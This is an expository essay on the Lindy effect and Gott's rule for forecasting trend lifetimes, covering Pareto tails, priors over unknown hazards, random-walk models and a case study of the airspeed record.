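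The rule's simplest forecast is that a thing will last as long again as it has lasted so far. Ord's work on the Lindy effect shows that if we make this forecast for every member of a population in every year of its life, half of the forecasts will be too short and half too long, whatever the distribution of lifetimes. Puzzlingly, this holds even for human beings, whose chances of survival get worse with age.

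For a woman who dies at 80, the estimate "as long again" is too short before she turns 40 and too long afterward. It is also too short in the first half of any other lifetime and too long in the second half, so the same balance holds for any mixture of lifetimes. Ord calls the estimate well-calibrated in this sense. The baseball example rests on the same fact, applied to a single evening instead of every year of a life.

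The errors balance, but they are large. At 20, the forecast for this woman is 40 years too short, and at 70 it is 60 years too long. The average size of the error over any lifetime is half that lifetime, which is 40 years in her case. Someone who always guessed 75 would have been wrong by five years until she was 75. Ord recommends the true median of the remaining lifetime, read off the survival curve at the present age. This estimate is equally balanced and has the smallest average error of any estimate. The two estimates agree at every age only when the chance of surviving to t falls in proportion to 1/t, which is the power-law distribution implied by Gott's rule. Ord also notes that the argument from the vague prior depends on "knowing exactly nothing", and that any further information about similar things will generally lead to a different forecast from the rule's.

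The bathing machine, a wooden cart in which swimmers could change while it rolled into the sea, is a good historical illustration. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, an online post, traces it for about 185 years, from an engraving of 1735 to its near-disappearance in the early 1920s, and recalculates the forecast for each year of its life.

| Year of forecast | Age | Forecast end | Error if the true end is 1920 |
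|---|---|---|---|
| 1745 | 10 | 1755 | 165 years too early |
| 1785 | 50 | 1835 | 85 years too early |
| 1828 | 93 | 1921 | 1 year too late |
| 1870 | 135 | 2005 | 85 years too late |
| 1910 | 175 | 2085 | 165 years too late |

The post counts a forecast as correct if the total lifespan it implies is within 25% of the true one, which means an end date between 1874 and 1966. Forecasts made between 1805 and 1851 pass, and that period is a quarter of the bathing machine's life. The author concludes that the Lindy effect is "usually wrong". But Gott's rule gives the "as long again" estimate only a 25% chance of coming that close, so this result is what the rule predicts. The problem is that the estimate is so imprecise.

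The author also found that a multiplier of 1.25 would have done best. This means forecasting every year that the bathing machine would last another quarter of its current age, which was correct for 40% of its life, from 1846 to 1920. The forecast is more accurate but no longer balanced, since it is too short for the first four fifths of any lifetime. A forecaster in 1905 had better evidence than any multiplier, because Britain had ended the legal segregation of bathing areas in 1901 and the use of bathing machines was falling fast.

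### Whether people use one prior or many

Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested whether people already use a different prior for each kind of thing they forecast. They asked 350 undergraduates to make one prediction for each of five kinds of quantity. For example, they asked how long a member of the House of Representatives would serve in total after serving 15 years so far, and how long a poem was if a friend's favourite line was line 5. Different students received different starting numbers, and the researchers compared the median answers with the best predictions they could calculate from real data.

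For lifespans, film running times, film takings, poem lengths and terms in the House, the researchers could not distinguish the students' answers from the best predictions. The answers followed differently shaped curves for different quantities, as the real distributions require. The students did not double every number, as a single vague prior of Gott's kind would have done. Under that prior, a man of 96 would be predicted to live to 192, and a film already 110 minutes long to run for 220. The students also predicted the baking times of cakes well, although these follow no simple curve. The researchers had to drop a question about marriages because 52% of students predicted that the marriage would last forever.

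The calculated predictions include the division by length. Without it, the best guess for the final takings of the film that has taken $40 million so far would be more than $100 million instead of about $60 million. The students' answers fitted the lower figure, so they reasoned as if the takings so far were a random point within the final total. This is evidence about how people think, but it does not settle whether Gott or Caves is right about the mathematics.

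The comparison used medians of many answers, so the finding also doesn't show that each student had an accurate prior. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, suspected that most of the accuracy came from combining many people's guesses, and built simpler models of individual guessing to test this.

The students did worst on the question about pharaohs. Their predictions had the right shape but were too high, and they varied more than the answers to any other question. Griffiths and Tenenbaum then asked another 35 students how long a typical pharaoh reigned. The median answer was 30 years, almost twice the true length. When the researchers put that figure into their model in place of the true one, its predictions closely matched the first group's answers.

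## The Lindy effect and the distributions that produce it

Caves proved that once a forecaster knows a thing's age, the forecast depends entirely on the prior. Under some priors, the expected remaining lifetime grows with age, which is called the Lindy effect. Several quite different processes can produce this effect, and they support different forecasts.

### From comedians to books

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where show-business regulars met at night to discuss other people's careers. Goldman (1964), in *Lindy's Law*, a column in The New Republic, reported their theory that a television comedian's life expectancy depends on his total exposure. A comedian with a weekly show was unlikely to last beyond the first season, while one who practiced "conservation of resources" by appearing only in specials and as a guest might last much longer. Goldman wrote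 that life expectancy is "proportional" to exposure, but in his examples more exposure goes with a shorter career.

The regulars seem to have thought that a comedian has a fixed stock of material and uses some of it up with every appearance. They would therefore expect a comedian who had been on television for a long time to have little time left there.

The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed the name in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982) for nearly the opposite idea. However much work a person has produced so far, he wrote, "it will on the average continue for an equal additional amount". The forecast total is therefore always twice the existing one, so whenever the work stops, it has reached half of its forecast total. Ord doubts that Goldman, or the regulars he described, had the same principle in mind, and Goldman's examples support that doubt.

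Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, applied the idea to time in *Antifragile* (2012). If a book has been in print for forty years, he expects it to stay in print for another forty, and if it survives ten more years, he expects another fifty. He adds that each year of survival "doubles the additional life expectancy". This contradicts his own example, in which ten years of survival add only ten years. Taleb limits the effect to "nonperishable" things, those with no natural upper limit on their lifespan, such as books and ideas. For perishable things, such as people and food, each day survived shortens the expected remaining life.

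### Growing with age, and growing in proportion to it

Taleb's book example is more specific than the claim he defends. According to Ord, Taleb claims in a footnote in *Antifragile* only that life expectancy rises with age, and treats the case where the remaining lifetime equals the age as special. Ord calls the general claim the broad Lindy effect. In a narrow Lindy effect, the remaining lifetime is a fixed multiple of the age, usually one. Mandelbrot meant the mean remaining lifetime, while the statistician Iddo Eliazar proposed in 2017 that the median could be used instead.

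A hazard that keeps falling is enough to produce the broad effect, in which the mean remaining lifetime rises with age. Suppose that the probability of lasting more than t years is S(t) = exp(−√t). The hazard is then inversely proportional to the square root of the age, as in Caves's compromise forecast for the journal Nature. The mean remaining lifetime at age a is 2(√a + 1) years, which is 8 years at age 9, 22 years at age 100 and 202 years at age 10,000. It grows without limit, but it becomes an ever smaller fraction of the age.

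Taleb's formal definition of the Lindy effect overlooks such cases because it misses any growth in expected remaining life that is slower than in proportion to age. In *Some (mis)Understanding of life Expectancy, with some good news* (2021), a post on his website, he divides the mean total lifetime of things that have passed age K by K, then takes the limit as K grows. He calls a limit above 1 the Lindy effect and writes that a limit of exactly 1 means life expectancy decreases with age. For the survival function above, the ratio is 1.02 at age 10,000 and tends to 1, yet the expected remaining life never stops growing.

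Evidence of the broad effect alone justifies expecting a twenty-year-old trend to have more time left than a five-year-old one, but it does not justify expecting either to last as long again as it already has.

### Why the mean and the median need different exponents

Growth in proportion to age leads to the Pareto distribution, in which

S(t) = (m/t)^α for every t above m,

where m is the shortest possible lifetime and α is the tail exponent. A larger α means that long lifetimes are rarer. For a thing of age a, the chance of lasting at least s longer is therefore

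(a/(a + s))^α.

The minimum m cancels, so only the age and the exponent matter.

The median remaining lifetime is the value of s at which this chance is one half, which is s = (2^(1/α) − 1) × a. With α = 1, the median remaining lifetime equals the age, which is Gott's rule. With α = 2, it is 0.41 times the age.

The mean remaining lifetime is the area under the curve (a/(a + s))^α from s = 0 onwards, because each further year adds to the mean in proportion to the chance of reaching it. If α is greater than 1, the area is a/(α − 1), which equals the present age when α = 2. If α = 1, the area is infinite, because every doubling of the age adds the same amount. For example, the stretch from 10 to 20 times the present age adds as much as the stretch from 100 to 200 times.

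The mean and the median remaining lifetime therefore cannot both equal the age. If Taleb's forty-year-old book has a mean of forty more years, its median is under seventeen, and if the median is forty, the mean is infinite. As Ord says, people who defend a narrow Lindy effect have to decide which of the two versions they are defending.

If trend lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, a trend that is eight years old has a (8/12)^α chance of lasting at least another four years.

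| Tail exponent α | Hazard at age 8 | Chance of 4 more years | Median remaining | Mean remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6% a year | 0.82 | 24 years | infinite |
| 1 | 12.5% a year | 0.67 | 8 years | infinite |
| 2 | 25% a year | 0.44 | 3.3 years | 8 years |

The hazard column uses the formula that the mathematician John D. Cook gives in a post on the Lindy effect, in which the hazard of a Pareto lifetime is α divided by the age. The trend's current risk of ending is 12.5% a year under one version of "as long again" and 25% under the other. Only the lower risk makes it likely that the trend will last four more years.

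Conversely, Eliazar showed that if the mean remaining lifetime is p times the age at every age, the lifetimes must follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1 + 1/p. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024) adapts his derivation, which uses the area A under the survival function S beyond age a. The mean remaining lifetime is A/S(a), and A shrinks at the rate S(a) as a increases. If A/S(a) equals pa, then A shrinks at a proportional rate of 1/(pa), so A must be proportional to a power of a.

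Balbi and Grimaldi ask how long a signal from an extraterrestrial technology is likely to last if astronomers detect one, and their answer depends heavily on the exponent. They allow durations from one year to a billion years and account for longer-lasting signals being more likely to reach us. With a tail exponent of 2, a detected signal has a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years, whereas with the Jeffreys prior the 95% limit is nearly a billion years.

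### Updating a Pareto forecast every year

With α = 1, the eight-year-old trend has an 8/12 chance of lasting four more years. Forecasting one year at a time gives the same answer. The chance of reaching age nine is 8/9, then 9/10 for ten, 10/11 for eleven and 11/12 for twelve, and these multiply to 8/12 because the intermediate terms cancel. Any other α raises every factor to the same power, so the cancellation still holds. Monton and Kierland's check of Gott's rule is one case of this. A forecaster who applies a Pareto rule at age eight and again at age nine will therefore never contradict the earlier forecast.

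With α = 2, the expected total lifetime is 16 years at age eight and 18 years at age nine, so each year of survival pushes the expected end date back by two years. This may make the forecast at age eight look too pessimistic, but that forecast already included a 21% chance that the trend would end within the year, at an average age of about 8.5. Weighting 18 years by 79% and 8.5 years by 21% gives 16 again, so the trends that end offset the higher forecasts for those that survive.

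Urenda, Aguilar and colleagues, in *Fuzzy Techniques, Laplace Indeterminacy Principle, and Maximum Entropy Approach Explain Lindy Effect*, prove that the Pareto form must follow if the forecast is also required to be the same whether time is measured in days or in years. The chance of lasting from age T to age S then depends only on the ratio S/T. For updating to be consistent, the chance of a sixfold increase in age must equal the chance of a doubling times the chance of a tripling, and likewise for every other pair of ratios. The only steadily decreasing functions with this property are powers, so the chance must be (T/S)^α.

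The proof does not fix α. The step to "as long again" relies on a principle of Laplace's, which is to assume that the future and the past are equally long when there is no reason to think either is longer. At best, this supports even odds that the future will be longer than the past, and hence α = 1. It does not support the mean version. Caves rejects the condition about units for anything with a known time scale.

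### A hazard that really falls

The simplest way to get a Lindy effect is for the thing itself to become less likely to fail as it ages. Taleb explains the effect this way. He calls things antifragile if shocks make them stronger, as when an institution learns from each crisis it survives. A growth trend would behave like this if each year of growth attracted investors and engineers who made the next year's growth more secure.

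Some species also have a hazard, or death rate, that falls with age. Population ecologists call them Type III, and they include many insects, frogs and grasses. They produce huge numbers of offspring, most of which die young. Ord uses them to argue against Taleb's division between perishable and nonperishable things, since a frog is as perishable as a person but its expected remaining life can grow as it ages. He adds that this may be true for only part of the frog's life, because wear may eventually raise the hazard again.

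A narrow effect requires the hazard to halve every time the age doubles. Learning or growing tougher gives no reason to expect that exact rate.

### A constant hazard of unknown size

The effect can occur without a falling hazard, as in the example of the atom of unknown half-life. Ord's main contribution is to show that this kind of uncertainty can lead to a Pareto forecast. He starts from a problem that Laplace discussed in 1814. An urn contains white and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws balls one at a time, replacing each before the next draw, and the first n are all white. The problem is to find the probability that the next ball is black.

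Laplace treated every proportion of white balls as equally likely at the start. If the proportion is w, the chance of n white balls in a row is w^n, and the average of w^n over w from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1). The chance of at least m more white balls after n is therefore (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After eight white balls, the chance that the next is black is 1 in 10, and the chance of four more white balls is 9/13, or 69%. For long runs this is practically the same as a Pareto forecast with α = 1, even though the urn's chance of producing a black ball is the same on every draw.

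The version for continuous time uses an integral. Suppose that a trend has a constant hazard k, and the forecaster considers every value of k from 0 to some maximum K equally likely. If k were known, the chance of surviving to t would be exp(−kt). Averaging over all the possible values gives

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt).

When Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt), which is a Pareto tail with α = 1.

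If K is 100% a year, the forecaster's average estimate of the hazard starts at 50% a year. Eight years of survival make the high values very improbable, and the average drops to 12.5%. The chance of four more years is then 67%, the same as under Gott's rule. If the forecaster had been sure from the start that the hazard was no more than 10% a year, the chance would be 85%. The trend's age would have changed the forecast only a little, because eight years of survival are unsurprising at such a low hazard.

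The exponent depends on how much weight the prior gives to hazards near zero, because only those remain plausible after a trend has lasted a long time. Equal weights give α = 1. A weight proportional to k, which makes tiny hazards improbable, gives α = 2, and a weight proportional to 1/√k, which favours them, gives α = 1/2. The rows of the table above can therefore be read as three assumptions about how likely the trend is to be almost unbreakable.

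Uncertainty about the hazard can produce a Lindy effect even when the hazard rises with age. Ord lets the hazard grow as a power of age, λ(t) = kt^β, where the forecaster knows β but not k. With equal weights on all values of k up to a maximum, the tail exponent α is β + 1. If the hazard rises in proportion to age, β is 1 and α is 2, so the mean remaining lifetime ends up equal to the age. The forecaster knows that such a trend becomes more likely to break each year, but each year it survives is also evidence that the hazard is rising slowly, and this evidence outweighs the effect of ageing. A long life therefore need not mean that a trend is growing stronger, since things that are wearing out can show the same pattern.

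### A population that loses its weak members

The same arithmetic applies to a group of things whose hazards differ. For example, a group might contain fifty flukes with a constant hazard of 40% a year and fifty solid trends with a constant hazard of 5%. At the start, the average hazard is 22.5%, and a trend picked at random has a 51% chance of lasting four years. After eight years, about two of the flukes and 34 of the solid trends are left. The average hazard has fallen to 7%, and a surviving trend's chance of lasting four more years has risen to 78%, although each trend's own hazard is unchanged.

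Ord points out that a mixture of distributions can show the Lindy effect even when none of its components does. Radioactive isotopes as a group show it, because older samples tend to be of longer-lived isotopes, but atoms of any one isotope do not. This contradicts Taleb's view that the effect holds at every level of detail, for each type of car as well as for cars in general. So even if technology trends in general show the effect, a narrower group, such as trends in battery prices, may not.

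*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) analyses how long facts last in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities, before newer facts replace them. In all the experiments, a log-normal distribution fitted these lifetimes better than the Weibull, a standard model in which the hazard either rises or falls throughout. The hazard of a log-normal lifetime climbs to a peak and then declines. In every cluster of facts, it was declining over most of the observed range, so within that range older facts were less likely to be replaced. The paper explains the log-normal shape as the result of mixing entities whose facts last for different typical times. Because the distribution is not Pareto, the data show the broad Lindy effect but do not support the stricter rule that something will last as long again as it already has.

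The survival curve alone is not enough to tell whether a population is losing its weak members or its members are growing stronger. Ord suggests either inspecting each object closely enough to see its own hazard or running repeated trials on the same object. A trend happens only once, so repeated trials are impossible, and inspecting it means studying what drives it.

### A random walk that ends at a barrier

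Taleb proposed another mechanism in a 2021 manuscript, *Lindy as Distance from an Absorbing Barrier*, which the *Official Research Biography of Nassim Nicholas Taleb* lists as a 2026 paper. Suppose that all firms start with the same cash reserve, that each firm's reserve then rises and falls at random with no tendency in either direction, and that a firm closes when its reserve reaches zero. Zero is called the absorbing barrier because the random movement stops there.

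The tail exponent for this process is 1/2. A random walk's typical distance from its start grows with the square root of time, and the chance that it has not yet hit the barrier falls in inverse proportion to that distance. This chance therefore halves each time the age quadruples. A firm of age a has an even chance of reaching age 4a, so its median remaining lifetime is 3a. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) shows that such a walk is practically certain to reach the barrier eventually, but that the mean time it takes is infinite.

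The power law sets in only after a time scale that grows with the square of the starting distance from the barrier, according to *Survival Probability of Random Walks and Lévy Flights on a Semi-Infinite Line* (2017). If the firm began with a reserve equal to one typical yearly swing, the time scale is one year, and at age eight its chance of surviving four more years is 82%, as in the table. If it began with a reserve of four yearly swings, the time scale is 16 years and the chance at age eight is 89%. Most such firms still have money at that age, and their hazard, which peaked at about 3% a year around age six, has barely begun to fall.

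An old firm is likely to last in this model because its reserve has probably drifted far above zero. Its age didn't cause that, so Ord's point about the urn applies here too, although the firm's health changes over time and the urn does not. A forecaster who can read the firm's accounts should ignore its age, since its prospects depend only on its current reserve.

### Where the effect fades

The results that rest on an unknown hazard all require that the hazard could be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the forecaster knows the trend has at least a 5% chance a year of ending, perhaps because a war or a financial crisis could interrupt it at any time. If every hazard from 5% to 100% a year is equally likely at first, the estimated hazard after t years is about 5% plus 1/t.

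Gott's rule gives an eight-year-old trend a 67% chance of lasting four more years, and an eighty-year-old trend a 95% chance. The floor cuts these to 55% and 78%. The median remaining lifetime never exceeds about 14 years, however old the trend gets. Trends with this hazard roughly follow Gott's rule when young and approach the atom's constant hazard as they age. The random walk also loses its power law if the firm's reserve tends to shrink, because the hazard then settles at a positive rate instead of falling towards zero.

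The effect also disappears if the hazard rises exponentially. Ord found that uncertainty about the scale can outweigh a hazard that grows as any power of age, but not one that doubles at regular intervals. If the hazard doubles every two years and the forecaster knows nothing about its starting level, the estimated hazard levels off at about 35% a year. The trend then has about a one in four chance of surviving another four years, however long it has lasted. If the forecaster also knows the starting level, survival prospects get steadily worse with age. Ord thinks this is why human lifespans show no Lindy effect. Our hazard rises exponentially in later life, and death records for millions of people have already established its scale, so one person's survival to 80 adds almost nothing to what a forecaster knows.

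The way a complicated system will age is hard to predict. *Emergent lifetime distribution from complex network systems aging* (2023) models a network whose components fail faster when the components connected to them have failed. Depending on the size of the network and the strength of the connections, the model produces a hazard that is constant, rises roughly as a power of age, or rises exponentially. An exponentially rising hazard rules out a Lindy effect, while the other two allow one if the scale is unknown. Knowing that a trend depends on many linked suppliers, for example, would not tell a forecaster which case applies.

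Ord also warns against trusting the far end of a Pareto forecast. If α is 1 or less, the mean depends entirely on lifetimes far longer than any on record, and something outside the model may cut those short. He considers the median and the 90th percentile safer, but advises caution even with these when the thing is already very old.

### Observed lifetimes and estimated ones

Ord distinguishes an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in the recorded lifetimes of a class of things, from an epistemic one, which appears in a forecaster's estimates. The two coincide if the forecaster knows the true distribution of lifetimes. Otherwise, either can occur alone. An atom of unknown half-life shows the epistemic effect but not the empirical one. Conversely, someone who wrongly believes that all isotopes decay at the same rate would not expect older samples to last longer, although the records would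 show that they do.

*Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) describes a simple way to test whether the Lindy effect holds for species. The method plots the number of species that last at least a given time on ordinary axes, then with one axis logarithmic, and then with both axes logarithmic. If the points come closest to a straight line with one logarithmic axis, the hazard is constant. If they do so with both, the survival function is a power law and older species have better prospects. For the Artiodactyls, the even-toed hoofed mammals such as deer and cattle, the hazard was constant, so a species' age does not help predict how much longer it will last.

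At the other extreme, nobody has any recorded lifetimes of extraterrestrial signals to plot. Balbi and Grimaldi assume a power law because they expect long-lasting transmitters to be expensive and technologies that have worked for a long time to go on working. Ord says that an epistemic effect is not really open to experimental refutation, and that it is better to ask which priors, models and evidence produce it. A single forecast of this kind is hard to refute, but a forecaster who makes many can check whether the trends given a 67% chance of surviving do so about two times in three.

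Someone who says that a ten-year-old trend will probably last another ten years could be making an empirical claim or an epistemic one. Supporting the empirical claim requires a list of finished trends of a similar kind, and the evidence on how long technology laws have lasted is directly relevant. The list has to be chosen carefully, because a mixture of very different trends can show an effect that is missing from each kind. The epistemic claim is justified only if the forecaster would really have given equal weight to every hazard down to zero and knows nothing else important about the trend. Cook attaches the same condition to his Pareto calculation, which takes into account only how long a technology has survived. A forecaster who has evidence of decline has to include it too, and for a trend whose growth has already begun to slow, that evidence could change the forecast far more than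 the trend's age does.

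## What counts as a trend's age and its end

Every forecast so far has assumed that the trend's age is known. Gott could test his rule on Broadway shows because each show has an opening night and a closing night. A trend has no such dates, so a forecaster has to decide what counts as its start and its end. Two forecasters who use the same rule and the same data can get very different answers if they choose different dates.

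### Choosing the two dates

Gott's rule gives a thing of age t a chance of

t/(t + y)

of lasting at least y more years. This is the same as 1/(1 + Y), with the further time counted in years instead of multiples of the age. Suppose that the data on a trend go back 30 years, that its growth rate last changed ten years ago, and that a journalist gave it its present name four years ago.

| Age counted from | Age | Chance of 4 more years | Chance of 10 more years |
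|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the data | 30 years | 88% | 75% |
| Last change of slope | 10 years | 71% | 50% |
| Date of naming | 4 years | 50% | 29% |

A trend's data may begin long after its growth did, and its name usually comes later still, as it did for Moore's law. Counting age from the last change of slope best fits the definition of a trend as growth at a roughly constant rate. Alexander does this in his Astral Codex Ten post, where the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape equals the time since it last did. Telling a change of slope from noise still takes judgement, and he admits that 2019, the usual starting date for AI's growth, is somewhat arbitrary.

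The end of a trend needs a definition too. A quantity that doubles every year grows sixteenfold in four years. If its growth rate drops by a tenth, it will grow about twelvefold, which is a tolerable difference. If the rate halves, it will grow only fourfold, and if growth stops, it will stay the same size. "Will the trend last four more years?" could refer to any of these changes.

For a ten-year-old trend, Gott's rule gives a 71% chance of avoiding each of the three endings for another four years. This figure can't be right for all three unless every slowdown is a full stop. A trend that has stopped has also slowed down, so avoiding any slowdown must be the least likely.

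The inconsistency disappears if a trend's age is counted from the same kind of event as the one being predicted. A forecaster who wants to know when growth will next slow down should count from the last slowdown, and one who wants to know when it will stop should count from when it began. The last halving of the growth rate was also a slowdown, so the time since the last slowdown cannot be longer than the time since the last halving. A more severe change is therefore never predicted to be more likely than a milder one. If growth last slowed 4 years ago, last halved 10 years ago and began 30 years ago, the chance that it continues for four more years is 50% without any slowdown, 71% without a halving and 88% without a full stop.

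### The airspeed record

On 28 July 1976 a US Air Force crew flew an SR-71 Blackbird, a reconnaissance jet, at 3,530 km/h over California. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which keeps the official aviation records, marked the anniversary in *40 Years Ago Today* (2016). Centrum.cz's *Vrátí se SR-71 Blackbird do vzduchu?*, a Czech news report of October 2026, confirms that the SR-71 is still the fastest crewed jet aircraft on record.

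Seventy years of official records led up to that flight. The table lists some of them, with the average growth between each record and the one above it.

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | piston | 41 | |
| September 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | piston | 204 | 26% |
| September 1931 | Supermarine S.6 | piston | 656 | 6.7% |
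| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | piston | 755 | 1.9% |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | jet | 976 | 4.0% |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | jet | 3,332 | 6.5% |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | jet | 3,530 | 0.5% |

The record's 85-fold rise can be seen as a single trend, but Alexander divides it into three or four generations of engine, each with its own rise and plateau. The growth rates support him. Piston aircraft gained 6.7% a year until 1931 and only 1.9% a year after that, and then jets took over. According to Centrum.cz, the engine used in the SR-71 and the closely related YF-12A got most of its thrust at top speed from a ramjet effect, in which the aircraft's speed compresses the incoming air. That design gained almost nothing after 1965.

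When the climb ended depends on the definition. It ended in July 1976 if the end is when the record stopped rising. It ended in May 1965 if the end is when growth fell below half its earlier rate, which puts the 1976 flight on a plateau. The earlier date is probably the better guide to the technology, because the SR-71 entered service in 1966, according to the FAI, and the 1976 flight therefore measured a capability about ten years old. Woolen explains in *SR-71 pilots, crew relive absolute speed record* that the flight took place that year because officials wanted to break some records to celebrate the 200th birthday of the United States.

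The gap between the two definitions is even larger for piston aircraft. The piston speed record rose from 755 km/h in 1939 to 855 km/h in 2017, or less than 0.2% a year. The trend ended in the 1930s if a halved growth rate counts as the end, but it was still going after 110 years if only a full stop counts.

Under either definition, forecasters learn when a trend ended only years later. By 1976 the record had already gone six and a half years without rising during the Second World War, and eleven years from 1965. Someone who waited for a longer gap than any before could not have declared the climb over until October 1987.

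If a forecaster had applied Gott's rule on the day of the 1976 flight, the trend's age would have depended on which upward trend the forecaster thought was under way.

| Climb counted from | Age in July 1976 | Even chance of ending by | Chance of continuing to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official record, 1906 | 69.7 years | 2046 | 58% |
| End of the fast early growth, 1913 | 62.8 years | 2039 | 56% |
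| First jet record, 1945 | 30.7 years | 2007 | 38% |
| First record with the last type of engine, 1965 | 11.2 years | 1987 | 18% |

The record did not rise again in those fifty years. The rule gave a more than 50% chance that the climb would still be going if it was treated as a single climb, and a less than 20% chance if only the latest generation's climb was counted. The generation reading was more accurate, but the climb in fact ended at once. The lower 95% limits in the table's four cases range from three and a half months to 21 months, so the outcome falls outside all four intervals.

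Gott could reasonably object that this test is unfair because it applies the rule on a special date, that of the last record, when the trend was ending. At the start of 1970, the rule would have given the single climb a 95% interval of 1.6 to about 2,500 more years. The climb lasted another six and a half years, so the forecast would have been right but too vague to use.

The last row has a worse problem. A forecaster in 1976 could have looked at the same eleven years and seen a plateau, with growth of 0.5% a year since 1965. The rule gives that plateau an 18% chance of lasting until 2026, and so an 82% chance that faster growth would resume by then. It also gives the climb an 82% chance of ending, so the forecaster can't use the rule to decide which of the two is the trend.

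When a trend ended also depends on how its quantity is defined. Top airspeed peaked in 1976 only if the trend is limited to crewed jets. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane launched in midair from a larger aircraft, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h with an air-breathing engine in 2004. Alexander's explanation for the 1976 peak is that nobody had enough economic or political reason to pay for the next generation.

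There is little sign of a new attempt to break the record. *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?* (D'Urso and Cenciotti, 2026) cites reports that NASA has been exploring whether a Blackbird could fly again, but that is the aircraft that set the present record. In November 2026 NASA announced a new crewed experimental aircraft, the X-70, with a planned cruising speed of about three quarters of the speed of sound.

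### From years to orders of magnitude

For growth at a steady rate, a forecast in years is also a forecast of how far the quantity will rise. Suppose that a quantity started at X₀ and has grown at a rate g for t years, so that it is now X = X₀ exp(gt). Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(X/X₀)/g.

If the growth continues at the same rate until it reaches a ceiling C, the remaining time is

R = ln(C/X)/g.

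The headroom is C/X, the factor by which the quantity can still grow. The remaining duration is log(C/X) divided by the growth rate. If the trend will last as long again as it already has, C/X must equal X/X₀, which means the quantity will multiply by as much as it already has. After a thousandfold increase, the forecast is another thousandfold increase, or a millionfold increase overall.

The growth rate also cancels out of the probabilities. If a quantity has grown by n orders of magnitude (factors of ten), Gott's rule gives a chance of n/(n + m) that it will grow by at least m more before the trend ends. After a thousandfold increase, the chance is 75% for at least another factor of ten, 50% for a factor of a thousand and 33% for a factor of a million. These chances are the same whether the first thousandfold increase took ten years or a hundred.

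A forecast of how long a trend will last can sound modest and still be a strong claim, as the airspeed record shows. By 1976 the record had grown 85-fold since 1906, an average of 6.6% a year. The rule gave that growth an even chance of continuing at the same rate for another seventy years, until 2046, which would multiply the record by 85 again, to about 300,000 km/h. That is more than ten times the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

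The start date can also matter more in this form. The Wright brothers' first flight, in 1903, covered the ground at about 11 km/h. Counting from that flight adds only three years to the climb's age in 1976, but it raises the growth so far to 321-fold and the even-odds speed to over a million km/h.

Growth towards a ceiling resembles what Taleb calls perishable things, because each year of it uses up some of the headroom. Growth that consumes a finite stock is the clearest case. If consumption doubles every year, each year uses about as much as all the earlier years together. A stock that is one thousandth used will run out in about ten years, and if it turns out to be ten times as large, it will last only about 3.3 years longer. Anyone who knows the growth rate and the fraction of the stock already used can calculate when it will run out, and knowing the trend's age doesn't improve the estimate.

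The ceiling is usually uncertain. Each further year of growth brings the trend closer to its ceiling, but it also rules out the lowest ceilings that the forecaster had considered possible. Whether the expected remaining growth rises or falls therefore depends on the forecaster's prior. Suppose that a forecaster is sure that the ceiling is at most six orders of magnitude above the starting level and considers every position below that, on a logarithmic scale, equally likely. After one order of magnitude of growth, the median remaining growth is 2.5 orders of magnitude. After three it is 1.5, and after five it is 0.5. Gott's rule gives medians of one, three and five for the same trend. An upper bound on the ceiling, even a very rough one, can therefore make the expected remaining growth shrink with age instead of increasing.

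The rule also gives a different answer if it is applied to the quantity instead of to time. Ord notes that the Lindy effect can hold for anything that accumulates, such as the number of people who have bought an album. If you are equally likely to be any of the album's eventual buyers, there is an even chance that at least as many people will buy it after you as before you. Suppose that total sales have doubled every year for ten years. Applying the rule to sales gives an even chance of one more year of this growth, and a 1 in 16 chance of four more years, since that would take a sixteenfold increase. Applying Gott's rule to the ten years gives a 71% chance of four more years.

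The chance of one more doubling is always one half, so the album's age doesn't affect how much longer its growth will last, just as a radioactive atom's age doesn't affect when it will decay. A scale-free forecast of the level is therefore a memoryless forecast of the duration. Whether to make a scale-free forecast of the level or of the duration depends on whether the forecaster is more like a random unit of the thing that is growing or a random moment in the trend's life.

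### When people ask how long a trend will last

Gott saw the Berlin Wall because he happened to be on holiday, which had nothing to do with the Wall's history, but people usually ask about a trend because something has drawn their attention to it. Whether they then overestimate or underestimate how long it will last depends on what that was.

If people ask because a trend is new, the rule's estimate tends to be too short, as it is when wedding guests estimate how long the marriage will last. Making a forecast whenever a record falls can have the same effect, because records often fall most frequently early on. About two thirds of the official airspeed records set from 1906 to 1976 came in the first half of that period. A reporter who had forecast "as long again" at each new record would have predicted too early an end about two times in three.

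If people ask because a trend has become large, the estimate tends to be too long. Suppose a fad doubles in size every year for twenty years and then stops, and the number of people who ask about it is proportional to its size. Half the questions then come in the final year, and only about one in a thousand comes in the first ten years. For nearly everyone who asks, an estimate that the fad will last "as long again" is far too long. They are in the same position as the album's buyers, for whom the right median is one more year.

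This bias need not affect a forecaster who knows the trend's age and can compare it with a list of finished trends. Two fads that start together and double every year are the same size at age ten, even if one is about to end and the other has ten years left. Fads attract attention because of their size, but size can't distinguish these two, so it cancels, as the random moment of observation does in Caves's proof. The list itself may still be biased. Fads that ended while they were small seldom get into the histories, so a list of famous ones will make the typical fad look more durable than it was.

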